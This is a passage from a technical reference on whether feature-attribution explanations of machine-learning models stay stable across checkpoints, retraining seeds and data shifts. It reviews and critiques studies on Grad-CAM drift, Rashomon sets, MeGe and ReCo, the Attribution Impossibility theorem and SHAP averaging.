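The leading model changes between explainers only for pneumonia. DenseNet201 leads on normal and COVID-19 images under both explainers, and InceptionV3 leads on tuberculosis and lung opacity under both. Without the weights, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as a negligible effect. The reversal is therefore fragile, but the amount of drift an auditor finds does depend on the explainer. InceptionV3's IoU is lower under Grad-CAM++ for every class, by 44% for COVID-19, while DenseNet201's hardly differs between the explainers.

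### Three objections to using several explainers

Elangovan and Ting answer three objections to their position, one of which is that a single well-chosen explainer is enough. They reply that there is no accepted method for choosing one, and that stability under one explainer may vanish under another. For the first point they cite the 84% figure from Krishna and colleagues' 25 interviews, which they call a large practitioner study. Their reply works against a general claim of stability, but it has less force when the explanation's use determines which explainer to test. If a hospital's software shows doctors only LayerCAM maps, an auditor can reasonably ask how much those maps have changed, and Elangovan and Ting allow claims limited in this way.

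Elangovan and Ting argue that drift matters even when accuracy holds, because doctors need explanations they can trust, and that their filter rules out corrected errors as a cause. The filter removes images on which a prediction went from wrong to right, but a network can be right both times for different reasons. If it identified tuberculosis from a hospital's label at epoch 8 and from the lungs at epoch 19, the image would pass the filter, and the drift would be an improvement. The networks also had different amounts left to learn. Between the two epochs, InceptionV3's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941.

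The third objection is that explainers measure different things, so disagreement is to be expected. Elangovan and Ting agree, and rightly say this is why one explainer can't support a general claim. But they also recommend DenseNet201 for medical use because its IoU is similar under both explainers (0.699 and 0.690), which doesn't follow. The similar values show that the two sets of maps changed by similar amounts on average. They don't show that the explainers highlighted the same regions, or that either was faithful, since an explainer that ignored the model would also give DenseNet201 a steady score.

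The design limits the conclusions further. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are close relatives applied to the same layer, so two methods as different as SHAP and Integrated Gradients might disagree more. The study covers one task and leaves out the 27.5% of images on which some network was wrong at one of the epochs, which are the images an auditor would most want to see. It reports no repeated training runs, so a second run of DenseNet201 might differ from the first as much as from InceptionV3. (How much separately trained models differ is a question for the next section.)

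The choice of epochs also makes the drift unusually large. At epoch 8, the layers that the heatmaps explain were still the general-purpose ones from ImageNet. Elangovan and Ting saved a checkpoint after every epoch, so they could have compared epochs 18 and 19 to see how much the heatmaps change when the network has almost stopped learning.

### When drift is learning and when it is a warning

Drift early in training is often healthy. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think through its later training. They collected instructions that the model had failed to follow at step 1,000 of fine-tuning, then measured how much each part of the preceding text contributed to its preference for a wrong next token over a right one. Attribution shifted most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the preference for the wrong token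 also fell markedly. The request and the answer so far pushed the model less towards the error. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the model paying more attention to the task.

Some of this shift was inevitable. The selected cases were ones the model had got wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement. The attributions divide up the model's preference for the wrong token, so they had to change when that preference weakened. It is more informative to look at which parts of the text lost influence.

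The size of the drift can't show whether it is good or bad, because new data, unlike a new random seed, can justify a change. For example, if the lender had corrected outdated income figures before retraining, a larger role for income would be a sign that the model had learned from better data.

Drift deserves investigation when it exceeds the noise floor, the outputs on the probe set have barely changed, and the features gaining influence are ones that shouldn't matter. Even then, the attribution is only suggestive, but the auditor can test it by removing the suspect feature from the input at both checkpoints. If deleting the printed text from an X-ray changes the diagnosis at epoch 19 but not at epoch 8, the network has probably learned a shortcut. If the deletion has no effect at either checkpoint, the explanation may have changed while the model still works the same way.

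## Do separately trained models give the same explanations?

Two checkpoints from one training run share a starting point and much of their history, so their explanations have a good chance of agreeing. Separately trained models have less in common. Apart from noise in the explainer, their explanations can differ for three main reasons:

- The developer used a new random seed on the same data. The applicants and their records are the same, so any difference between the explanations is arbitrary.
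- The training data differ slightly, for example because the developer left out a random fifth of the records. A large difference then means that the explanation depends on which records happened to be included.
- The data are newer and the world has changed. A different explanation may then be correct.

Experiments often mix these causes. In one test, Caraker and colleagues found that 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when each new seed also changed the split between training and test cases. With the split fixed, 23% did, so more than a third of the apparent instability came from changing the split rather than from the randomness of training.

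### A new seed on the same data

The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error $L(f)$ is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's error. These models perform about equally well on a task but may work differently. Nobody can list all such neural networks, so researchers train many and keep the ones that perform well.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) looked at which part of training causes the differences. They trained groups of 100 networks, varying only one thing within each group: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they measured the share of top features that the two explanations had in common. Their four explainers, including plain gradients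 and Integrated Gradients, don't use random sampling, so the differences came from the networks.

On the three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap. On the two image datasets, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effects. The number of near-optimal models did not reliably indicate how much they disagreed. Varying the initial weights often produced the smallest sets of near-optimal models (Rashomon sets), because accuracy varied more, but the models in those sets often disagreed more about individual predictions.

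A developer can make both training and the resulting explanations repeatable by fixing every seed. But this only selects one model from the Rashomon set, so the applicant's top reason still depends on an arbitrary choice of seeds.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose that two retrained models share some of their top five features. To judge whether the overlap is high, an auditor needs a null baseline. If each model picked its top $k$ features at random from $d$, the expected Jaccard overlap would be

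$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{d-k}{k-m}}{\binom{d}{k}}\cdot\frac{m}{2k-m}$$

where $m$ is the number of features in common. With five features out of 20, the two sets share none 19% of the time, one 44% of the time, two 29% of the time and three or more 7% of the time. The expected overlap is about 0.15. It depends heavily on the number of features.

| Features in the model | Size of each top set | Expected overlap by chance |
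|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.72 |

An experiment in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) fits the first row. It trained six models to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by land and sea, and compared SHAP rankings over 20 retrainings of each. Logistic regression was the most stable over all 47 features, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree-based models. By top-5 overlap, the tree-based models were the most stable, at 0.76 and 0.80, while one neural network scored 0.38. Most of the 47 features barely matter, and the tree-based models ranked those almost at random, which lowered their correlation without affecting the top five.

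Even 0.38 is about six times the chance level. Training isn't the only source of the variation, because each seed also changed the data split and the shipments explained. Logistic regression has a single best solution for a given dataset, so its variation probably came almost entirely from those changes and from SHAP's sampling.

Separately trained models tend to agree more on broader explanations. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), neural networks trained with different seeds to plan delivery routes agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 95 to 99% of the time for one type of network, but only about 63% of the time for some others. Broader explanations are also more likely to agree by chance, since there are fewer families than stops to choose from.

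Random sets are an easy baseline to beat because real features aren't equally likely to rank near the top. If income matters for nearly every applicant, even explanations of different applicants will overlap. Hwang and colleagues use a stricter baseline for rankings, the Mallows model, which starts from one shared order and shuffles it by a controlled amount. They count a disagreement as large if it exceeds the smallest average distance that the model gives over a range of shuffling levels. An auditor could also compare one applicant's explanation from the first model with a different applicant's from the second. If the overlap is as high as it is when both explanations are for the same applicant, the auditor can learn little about either applicant from the agreement.

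### Training noise and explainer noise

Hwang and colleagues use two seeds to separate differences between models from noise in SHAP. The model seed controls training and model selection, and the explainer seed controls which 100 background cases SHAP uses to fill in missing features. They first hold the explainer fixed and retrain the model five times, then hold the model fixed and run SHAP five times. Each set of five runs gives ten pairs of explanations per applicant.

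Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on the two small datasets (392 and 988 cases), while the explainer caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 cases each). This is likely because more data makes retrained models more alike, while SHAP still draws only 100 background cases. A developer can reduce explainer noise with a larger background set, but a better estimate of each model's explanation won't make two different models' explanations match.

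The separation is imperfect because the explainer seed doesn't always control which sets of features SHAP samples. German Credit, one of the small datasets, has 16 features and therefore 65,536 possible sets, but SHAP could use at most 1,024. Some of the disagreement attributed to retraining there may be explainer noise. The method is also slow. One setting on one large dataset took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and five runs took five times as long.

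The first section reported that straight-line distance found almost none of the changes that top-3 overlap revealed. An earlier version of the same research by Hwang and colleagues shows that this happened because, in German Credit, one feature dominates and the next few have nearly equal scores. For example, if one run gives the scores (0.40, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09) and a second gives (0.40, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12), no score moves by more than 0.03, the straight-line distance is 0.045 and the cosine similarity is 0.995. But the two runs share only one of their top three features, so the top-3 overlap is 0.20. Measures of magnitude give most weight to the large scores, and here the large score didn't change.

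The problem remained for confident predictions. Their SHAP scores fluctuated less but were also smaller, so small fluctuations could still change the order of the features.

### A hundred equally good text classifiers

Comparing every pair of models becomes slow as the number of models grows, so Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compare each model's explanation with the mean explanation. They trained 200 copies of the French language model CamemBERT, differing only in their random seeds, to tell news reports from opinion articles. They kept the 100 most accurate, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and explained only texts to which all 100 gave the same label.

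An earlier proposal was the signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the variation between words in the mean explanation by the average variation of each word's score between models. This ratio can miss disagreement about which words matter more. Suppose one model gives two words the scores (3, 3) and another gives them (1, 1). If the models instead give (3, 1) and (1, 3), each word has the same mean and spread, so the ratio is unchanged, although the models now rank the words in opposite orders. Correlation with the mean detects such changes, but it misses a constant added to all of a model's scores, so Bogaert and colleagues also plot the spread of scores for each word.

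They correlate each model's explanation with the mean explanation of the other models. Including the model itself in the mean would inflate the correlation, especially when there are few models. If $m$ explanations are unrelated, each correlates with the mean of all $m$ at about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.45 for five models. With the model left out, the expected correlation is about 0.

Explanations varied much more between models when more layers were trained. Bogaert and colleagues compared each model's seven highest-scoring words in one 51-word text. When they trained only the final classification layer, the top-seven lists of all 100 models contained just ten different words in total. When they fine-tuned all the layers, most of the words in the text appeared in at least one model's top seven.

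In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) applied the same measure to tasks with a known answer. In the first task, every sentence in one class contained the name "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James". All the models were 100% accurate and their explanations were almost identical. In the second task, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. For that class, the average correlation with the mean fell to about 0.7.

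The explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, can only score words that are in the text, so it cannot show that a missing word was the reason for a model's output. The scores also seem to depend partly on position, with higher averages at the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Much of a correlation of 0.7 may therefore come from patterns that the models share whatever the text contains, which would make it less impressive than a comparison with a null baseline of 0 suggests.

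Correlation with the mean also makes individual models look more alike than they are, because averaging removes noise from one side of the comparison. If every pair of models has the same correlation $r$, then each model's correlation with the mean of many others is about $\sqrt{r}$. A correlation of 0.7 with the mean therefore corresponds to about 0.5 between two individual models. The correlation between pairs is more relevant to a lender, which replaces one model with another.

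### Do the explanations form groups?

The mean can mislead in another way. If half the models rely on one feature and half on another, the mean explanation credits both features and describes none of the models. Bogaert and colleagues left open whether their explanations formed such groups. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, looked for groups directly, in four steps:

1. Train the same type of model many times on one split of the data.
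2. For each model, average the SHAP scores of test cases near the decision boundary to get one list of scores.
3. Scale all the lists to the same length and sort them into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.
4. Accept the groups only if they are well enough separated, and otherwise report a single group.

On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations from repeatedly trained neural networks formed one group. On Adult Income, the explanations from 200 networks formed two groups in each of five splits, although the networks' accuracy stayed at about 85%. Bensmail reports entropy scores of 0.925 to 0.977 for the balance between the groups, which means the smaller group held roughly 34 to 41% of the networks. In one group, capital gains pushed the prediction strongly away from a high income, and in the other only weakly. For one person, two networks, one from each group, both gave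 a probability of 0.500 but had very different explanations.

The evidence for two separate groups is weaker than it looks. The silhouette score measures separation by comparing each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, and its maximum is 1. For Adult Income, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.57. Points spread evenly along a line, with no groups at all, would score about 0.62 if k-means cut the line in half.

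This happened in Bensmail's third experiment. As the strength of a penalty on large weights varied in logistic regression, the explanations moved along a continuous path, but the method still divided them into two groups. The Adult Income groups recurred across data splits, but that doesn't show they are separate, because the two halves of a single elongated cloud would recur too. An auditor should plot the explanations and check for a gap between the groups before reporting that a model has two distinct ways of reaching its decisions.

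If the gap is real, it affects the practice of averaging explanations over several models, a common remedy for instability that the next section examines. Bensmail calls an average over separate groups a "ghost explanation" because it may not match any model the developer could deploy.

### Slightly different data: MeGe and ReCo

A new seed leaves the training data alone. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, changed the data instead. They argued that a good explanation of an image should hold up when that image is missing from the training set, and proposed two measures, mean generalizability (MeGe) and relative consistency (ReCo). Both start with the same procedure:

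1. Divide the data into $k$ equal parts, or folds, and train $k$ networks, each without one of the folds.
2. For each image, take the network that never trained on it. Measure the distance between its explanation and the explanation from each of the other networks, which did train on it.
3. If both networks classify the image correctly, put the distance in a set called $S^{=}$.
4. If exactly one of them is right, put the distance in a set called $S^{\neq}$. If both are wrong, discard it.

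With the five folds that Fel and colleagues used, any two networks have three-quarters of their training data in common. MeGe uses only the cases where both networks are right, and turns the average distance into a score:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{mean}(S^{=})}$$

ReCo measures how well a single cut-off $\gamma$ can separate the two sets. When one network is right and the other is wrong, their explanations should differ, so the distances in $S^{\neq}$ should be larger:

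$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\bigl[\mathrm{TPR}(\gamma)+\mathrm{TNR}(\gamma)-1\bigr]$$

TPR is the share of $S^{=}$ at or below the cut-off, and TNR is the share of $S^{\neq}$ above it. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of distances on each side of the cut-off instead. In that version, a single extreme distance can produce a high score, so the standard rates given here are safer.)

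Suppose $S^{=}$ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and $S^{\neq}$ contains 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean of $S^{=}$ is 0.2, so MeGe is 1/1.2, or 0.83. No cut-off does better than 0.3, which puts all of $S^{=}$ and two-thirds of $S^{\neq}$ on the correct side, so ReCo is 1 + 0.67 − 1, or 0.67.

If an explainer gives the same map for every network, all its distances are 0, so its MeGe is a perfect 1. But its ReCo is 0, because both sets contain only zeros and any cut-off that puts $S^{=}$ on the correct side puts $S^{\neq}$ on the wrong side. This is the main advantage of ReCo over the stability measures in the previous section, most of which give a high score to an explanation that never changes.

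ReCo assumes that networks with different predictions should have different explanations, which doesn't always hold. Two networks might rely on the same lesion in a scan but classify it differently, one as malignant and the other as benign. Their heatmaps could both be faithful and almost identical, because a heatmap shows which parts of the scan a network used, not how it used them. ReCo would penalize the explainer for this similarity.

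MeGe also depends on the choice of distance. Fel and colleagues used one minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation, so two exactly opposite rankings have a distance of 0, as if they were identical. An auditor of a loan model should leave out the absolute value. With the absolute value, the distance can't exceed 1, so MeGe can't fall below 0.5, yet the paper reports 0.40 for plain gradients and 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet photographs. Those figures must have come from a different distance or scale.

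To check the measures, Fel and colleagues damaged networks by adding noise to their weights or training them on wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, while a standard faithfulness score hardly changed. A faithfulness score should hold steady in this test, since an explanation can be faithful to a bad model. Because MeGe and ReCo also depend on the quality of the model, a low score on either may come from the model, the explainer or both.

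Their main positive result is for *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose design guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input does. These are the ReCo scores on CIFAR-10 images for networks of similar accuracy.

| Explainer | Ordinary network | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradients | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
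| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The largest gains were for explainers based on gradients with respect to the input, which a 1-Lipschitz network bounds. MeGe also rose for every explainer except Grad-CAM++. Changing the model can therefore improve the stability of explanations more than changing the explainer. However, all the networks were only 78% (±4 points) accurate, while ordinary networks trained by Apicella and colleagues reached about 86% on the same images. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would give up by choosing a 1-Lipschitz network over a stronger ordinary one.

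### When the data have changed

A lender may tell an applicant that a low salary was the main reason for refusal. The applicant finds a better-paid job, but by then the lender has retrained the model on newer data and the main reason is the credit score. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied what makes such changes larger or smaller. Their theory covers gradient explanations of a network that a developer fine-tunes on shifted data, and has two parts:

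$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_x f_2-\nabla_x f_1\rVert \le K\,\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert$$

The first part limits how far the parameters $\theta$ can move. This limit grows with the size of the data shift $d(D_1,D_2)$ and with $L$, the original model's sensitivity to its input. It shrinks as $\gamma$ increases, where $\gamma$ here is the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. $C$ is a small constant. The second part limits how far the explanations can move for a given change in the parameters. For the simple networks that Meyer and colleagues analysed, the limit on $K$ grows with the curvature of the activation function, or how sharply its slope can change. ReLU has a sharp corner. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and its parameter $\beta$ sets the curvature.

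They tested this on World Health Organization life expectancy data by training on the years before 2012 and then on the full dataset. The table gives the average change in the gradient explanations.

| Network | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
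| Softplus with β = 10, weight decay 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Softplus with β = 5, weight decay 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

The effect of weight decay may be partly due to scale, since smaller parameters tend to produce smaller gradients and so smaller changes in the explanations. But weight decay also improved agreement on the top five features and their signs, which doesn't depend on scale. In tests with artificial noise in the data, larger shifts produced larger changes in the explanations, as expected from the theory.

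The choice of explanation method mattered even more. On the HELOC credit data with added noise, Meyer and colleagues measured how often the old and new models had the same top three features with the same signs. The rate was 7% for plain gradients, 18% for LIME, 19% for SHAP and 90% for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's averaging probably explains its high rate, but averaging over a wide enough range of inputs would give many applicants nearly the same explanation. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad's ReCo score was only 0.02, so its maps differed about as much when both networks were right as when one was wrong. Its stability on credit data is a reason to test it further before adopting it.

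On Adult Income, plain gradients had a top-5 agreement of 0.85, which is close to chance. The version of the dataset that Meyer and colleagues used has only six features, and two random sets of five from six share 83% of their members on average.

They advise developers to use low-curvature activations and as much weight decay as accuracy allows, and to fine-tune models instead of retraining them from scratch. Following this advice would help the applicant who changed jobs, but it could also slow a model's response to real changes in the economy. The explanations would then stay the same because the model was out of date. Their retrained networks began from the same initial weights as the originals, so a lender that changes the seed as well as the data should expect larger differences.

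### What it costs to reuse an old explanation

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* examined how well old explanations work for a new model. It used card transactions whose features drifted over time, but statistical tests found no change in how the features related to fraud. The models were isolation forests, which flag a transaction as unusual if a few random splits separate it from the rest. The explainer scored each feature by how much it helped to separate the transaction.

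The study trained its first model on the earliest 60% of the transactions. For each of four later periods, it trained a new model on all the data up to and including that period. To test an explanation, it replaced the explanation's top five features with typical values and measured how far the new model's score moved. Replacing the features from the old model's explanation moved the score 72 to 77% as far as replacing those from the new model's own explanation, but still about 14 to 16 times as far as replacing random features.

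The gap didn't widen over the four periods, so the study describes it as a fixed drawback of using an older explanation. A bank that needs an accurate account of a current decision should produce a new explanation after every update, although the old one is still a useful rough guide. The evidence covers one dataset, one type of model and one explainer.

Drift may not be the cause of the 23 to 28% loss, however. The loss appeared in full after the first update and then stayed level, whereas drift would probably have made it grow as the data moved further from the original period. A new random seed could also produce this pattern. The study doesn't compare two forests trained on the same data with different seeds, so we don't know how much of the loss comes from retraining alone.

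## Can an explanation be both faithful and stable?

An explainer that returns the same scores for every input is perfectly stable but worthless. It still gets the best possible score on any measure that rewards only low sensitivity to the input, as Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*.

If retraining changes how a model works, a faithful explanation has to change too, which makes it less stable. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats sensitivity to the model's parameters as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness.

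Between these extremes, making an explanation more stable can either increase or reduce its faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over inputs close to the one being explained, and in most of their experiments this lowered both sensitivity and infidelity. This is probably because a gradient measures the slope at a single point, and the average slope nearby often better predicts the effect of a larger change. But *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites research in which averaging over a region drastically reduced faithfulness.

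### Repeatability and faithfulness in intrusion detection

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured the repeatability and faithfulness of explanations for models that detect attacks in network traffic. They tested a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, on four datasets. To measure repeatability, they explained the same records several times without changing the model and computed the Jaccard overlap of the top features. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked features with average values and correlated the size of the attributions with the drop in the model's score.

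These are the averages over the four datasets. DeepLIFT is an explainer that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

| Explainer and classifier | Faithfulness | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, random forest | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| SHAP, XGBoost | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural network | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| DeepLIFT, neural network | 0.51 | 1.00 |
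| LIME, random forest | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| LIME, neural network | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| LIME, XGBoost | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Five combinations were perfectly repeatable, but only because each was a deterministic calculation. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.79.

LIME is a more interesting case because it samples at random. On two of the datasets, its top features were the same in every run for all three classifiers, but its faithfulness in these six cases ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, so perfect repeatability did not guarantee a high faithfulness score. On another dataset, its explanations of the neural network had a faithfulness of 0.50 and a repeatability of only 0.37. A low faithfulness score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since correct Shapley values can score −1 on a similar test.

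El-Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a version of LIME that avoids impossible records, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP flags set. In the six perfectly repeatable cases, this version's average repeatability was only 0.575, which they interpret as variability that standard LIME had missed. Its faithfulness was also lower in five of the six cases and the same in the other. Across all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, the two measures moved in the same direction in ten, so there was no sign of a trade-off between them. (The audit doesn't report the number of repeats, the number of top features or the random seeds, so nobody can reproduce these figures exactly.)

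Both measures describe one fixed model at a time. Faithfulness and stability conflict when one explanation has to describe several models.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues turned this conflict into a theorem, the *Attribution Impossibility*. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP score over many cases. They define three properties of a feature ranking:

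- It is *faithful* to a model $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that the possible models have the *Rashomon property*: for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. No ranking can then be faithful to all the models, stable and complete at once.

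No complete ranking can be both faithful and stable for the two loan models from the first section. The first model scores income above the debt-to-income ratio, and the retrained model scores the ratio above income. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Either order contradicts one model's scores, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

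The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem with the Rashomon property as its only assumption. Caraker and colleagues found two inconsistencies in their original axioms while translating their wider theory into Lean.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this reference. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the explainer's scores, whether or not those scores accurately describe the model. A ranking copied from a bad explainer would count as faithful, so an auditor can't use the theorem to decide which explainer to trust.

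### Why correlated features swap places

Applicants with higher incomes tend to have lower debt-to-income ratios, so a model can often use either feature in place of the other. This matters particularly in gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, where each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

Suppose the first tree splits on income because income is slightly more predictive in the random sample of applicants. This split removes part of the signal that income and the ratio share. Income remains slightly better at predicting the remaining errors, so later trees tend to split on it too. With another seed, the first tree may split on the ratio, which then gains the advantage. The two models make nearly the same predictions, but their features get different scores.

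In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) tested this account on simulated data with five equally important features, correlated at 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, its importance scores became more concentrated on one feature. The concentration did not grow when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the scores. Making a model larger may therefore make its explanations less reproducible.

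Correlated features swap ranks often only if they are about equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped between XGBoost models 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and flipped only 2% of the time.

Caraker and colleagues introduce their theorem with a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio switch order in about half of retrainings. In their own simulation of lending data, the two features switched order only 8% of the time, even though their correlation was 0.99.

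It isn't clear how much two features must differ in importance to prevent flips. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

### The survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, with different seeds, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score on a fixed set of cases. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, positive or negative, they calculated the flip rate, which is the share of models that disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They called a dataset unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10%, or at least three of the 20 models.

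By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. In a repeat of the analysis on eight datasets with different model settings, between 50% and 75% were unstable.

The paper's introduction says that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey doesn't show this. A dataset counts if any pair of features in the ranking is unstable, even the 40th and 41st. This also helps explain the high rate for large datasets, which have many more pairs.

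Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. If 10% of all possible models would reverse a pair, the survey had only a 32% chance of flagging it. But the survey could also flag pairs that belong below the threshold. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% had a 7.5% chance of being flagged. With 20 independent pairs like this, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%. The true figure could therefore be lower or higher than 68%.

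### Averaging over many models

The theorem leaves a way out, which is to give up completeness and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages SHAP scores over many models and leaves the deployed model unchanged. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, limiting each tree to a random subset of the features.
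2. Keep the models whose performance is close to the best.
3. Select up to 30 that differ as much as possible in the features they use.
4. Compute SHAP scores for each selected model and average them.
5. Check which features' scores still vary widely between models.

Simply retraining with new seeds and averaging the scores works nearly as well as DASH. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, both methods had a stability score of about 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a single model. Their advantage over a single model was much larger on the breast cancer data, where DASH scored 0.925, averaging over seeds scored 0.862, and a single model scored 0.376.

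Averaging doesn't produce exact ties by itself, because two averages are almost never equal. The auditor needs a rule for deciding when they are too close to rank, and for this Caraker and colleagues use a Z-test:

$$Z_{jk} = \frac{|\bar\varphi_j - \bar\varphi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two features' average scores over $M$ models. $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two scores. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the auditor treats the features as tied.

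Suppose the gap between income and the debt-to-income ratio is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05. $Z$ is 0.89 with five models, so the features are tied, but it rises to 2.0 with 25 models, so the auditor can rank them. Even then, if the differences follow a normal distribution, about 34% of individual models will reverse the order.

Passing the test therefore means that the order of the *averages* is fairly certain, but the next retrained model may have a different order. Caraker and colleagues blur this distinction when they say that pairs above 1.96 flip no more than about 2.5% of the time, apart from a correction term. For 25 models, their own formula gives a flip rate of up to 35% between individual models.

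The test had the same problem on the breast cancer data, where it flagged only 47 of the roughly 170 pairs with flip rates above 10%. A lender that replaces one model with another should instead count the reversals among individual retrained models. If score differences are roughly normal, fewer than 5% of models will reverse a pair when the gap is more than 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.082 in this example.

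### How many models are enough?

To estimate how many models to average, Caraker and colleagues give the formula

$$M_{\min} = \left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap between the two features' scores, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a gap of 0.02, this is 2.71 × 0.0025/0.0004 = 16.9, so the auditor needs 17 models.

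The constant 2.71 corresponds to a 5% error rate. Averaging over $M$ models reduces the standard deviation of the difference to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. For the average to have only a 5% chance of putting the two features in the wrong order, the gap must be at least 1.645 of these standard deviations, and 1.645² is 2.71. Two auditors who each trained their own 17 models would still disagree about 9.5% of the time. An error rate of 1% would require 34 models. At the original error rate, halving the gap to 0.01 would require 68 models. If the gap is zero, no number of models is enough, and a tie is the only reasonable answer.

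In practice the auditor doesn't know the gap. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating it from a pilot run of five models, but in this example the standard error of that estimate would be 0.022, which is larger than the gap itself. The auditor could easily get an estimate of 0.04, for which the formula gives only five models.

Their evidence from breast cancer is also weaker than it seems. For perimeter and area, the formula gives about 120 models. They report that the flip rate fell from 29.8% with ensembles of 25 models to zero with ensembles of 50. But they had trained only 50 models in total, so every ensemble of 50 contained the same models and the flip rate had to be zero.

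### One ranking for many models

The theorem limits how well one ranking can explain many models. It doesn't show that the explanation of any particular model is wrong. If a lender keeps using one model, a ranking of that model's features can be faithful and complete, and it won't change unless the model or the explainer's settings change. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and say the instability arises when someone retrains or compares models.

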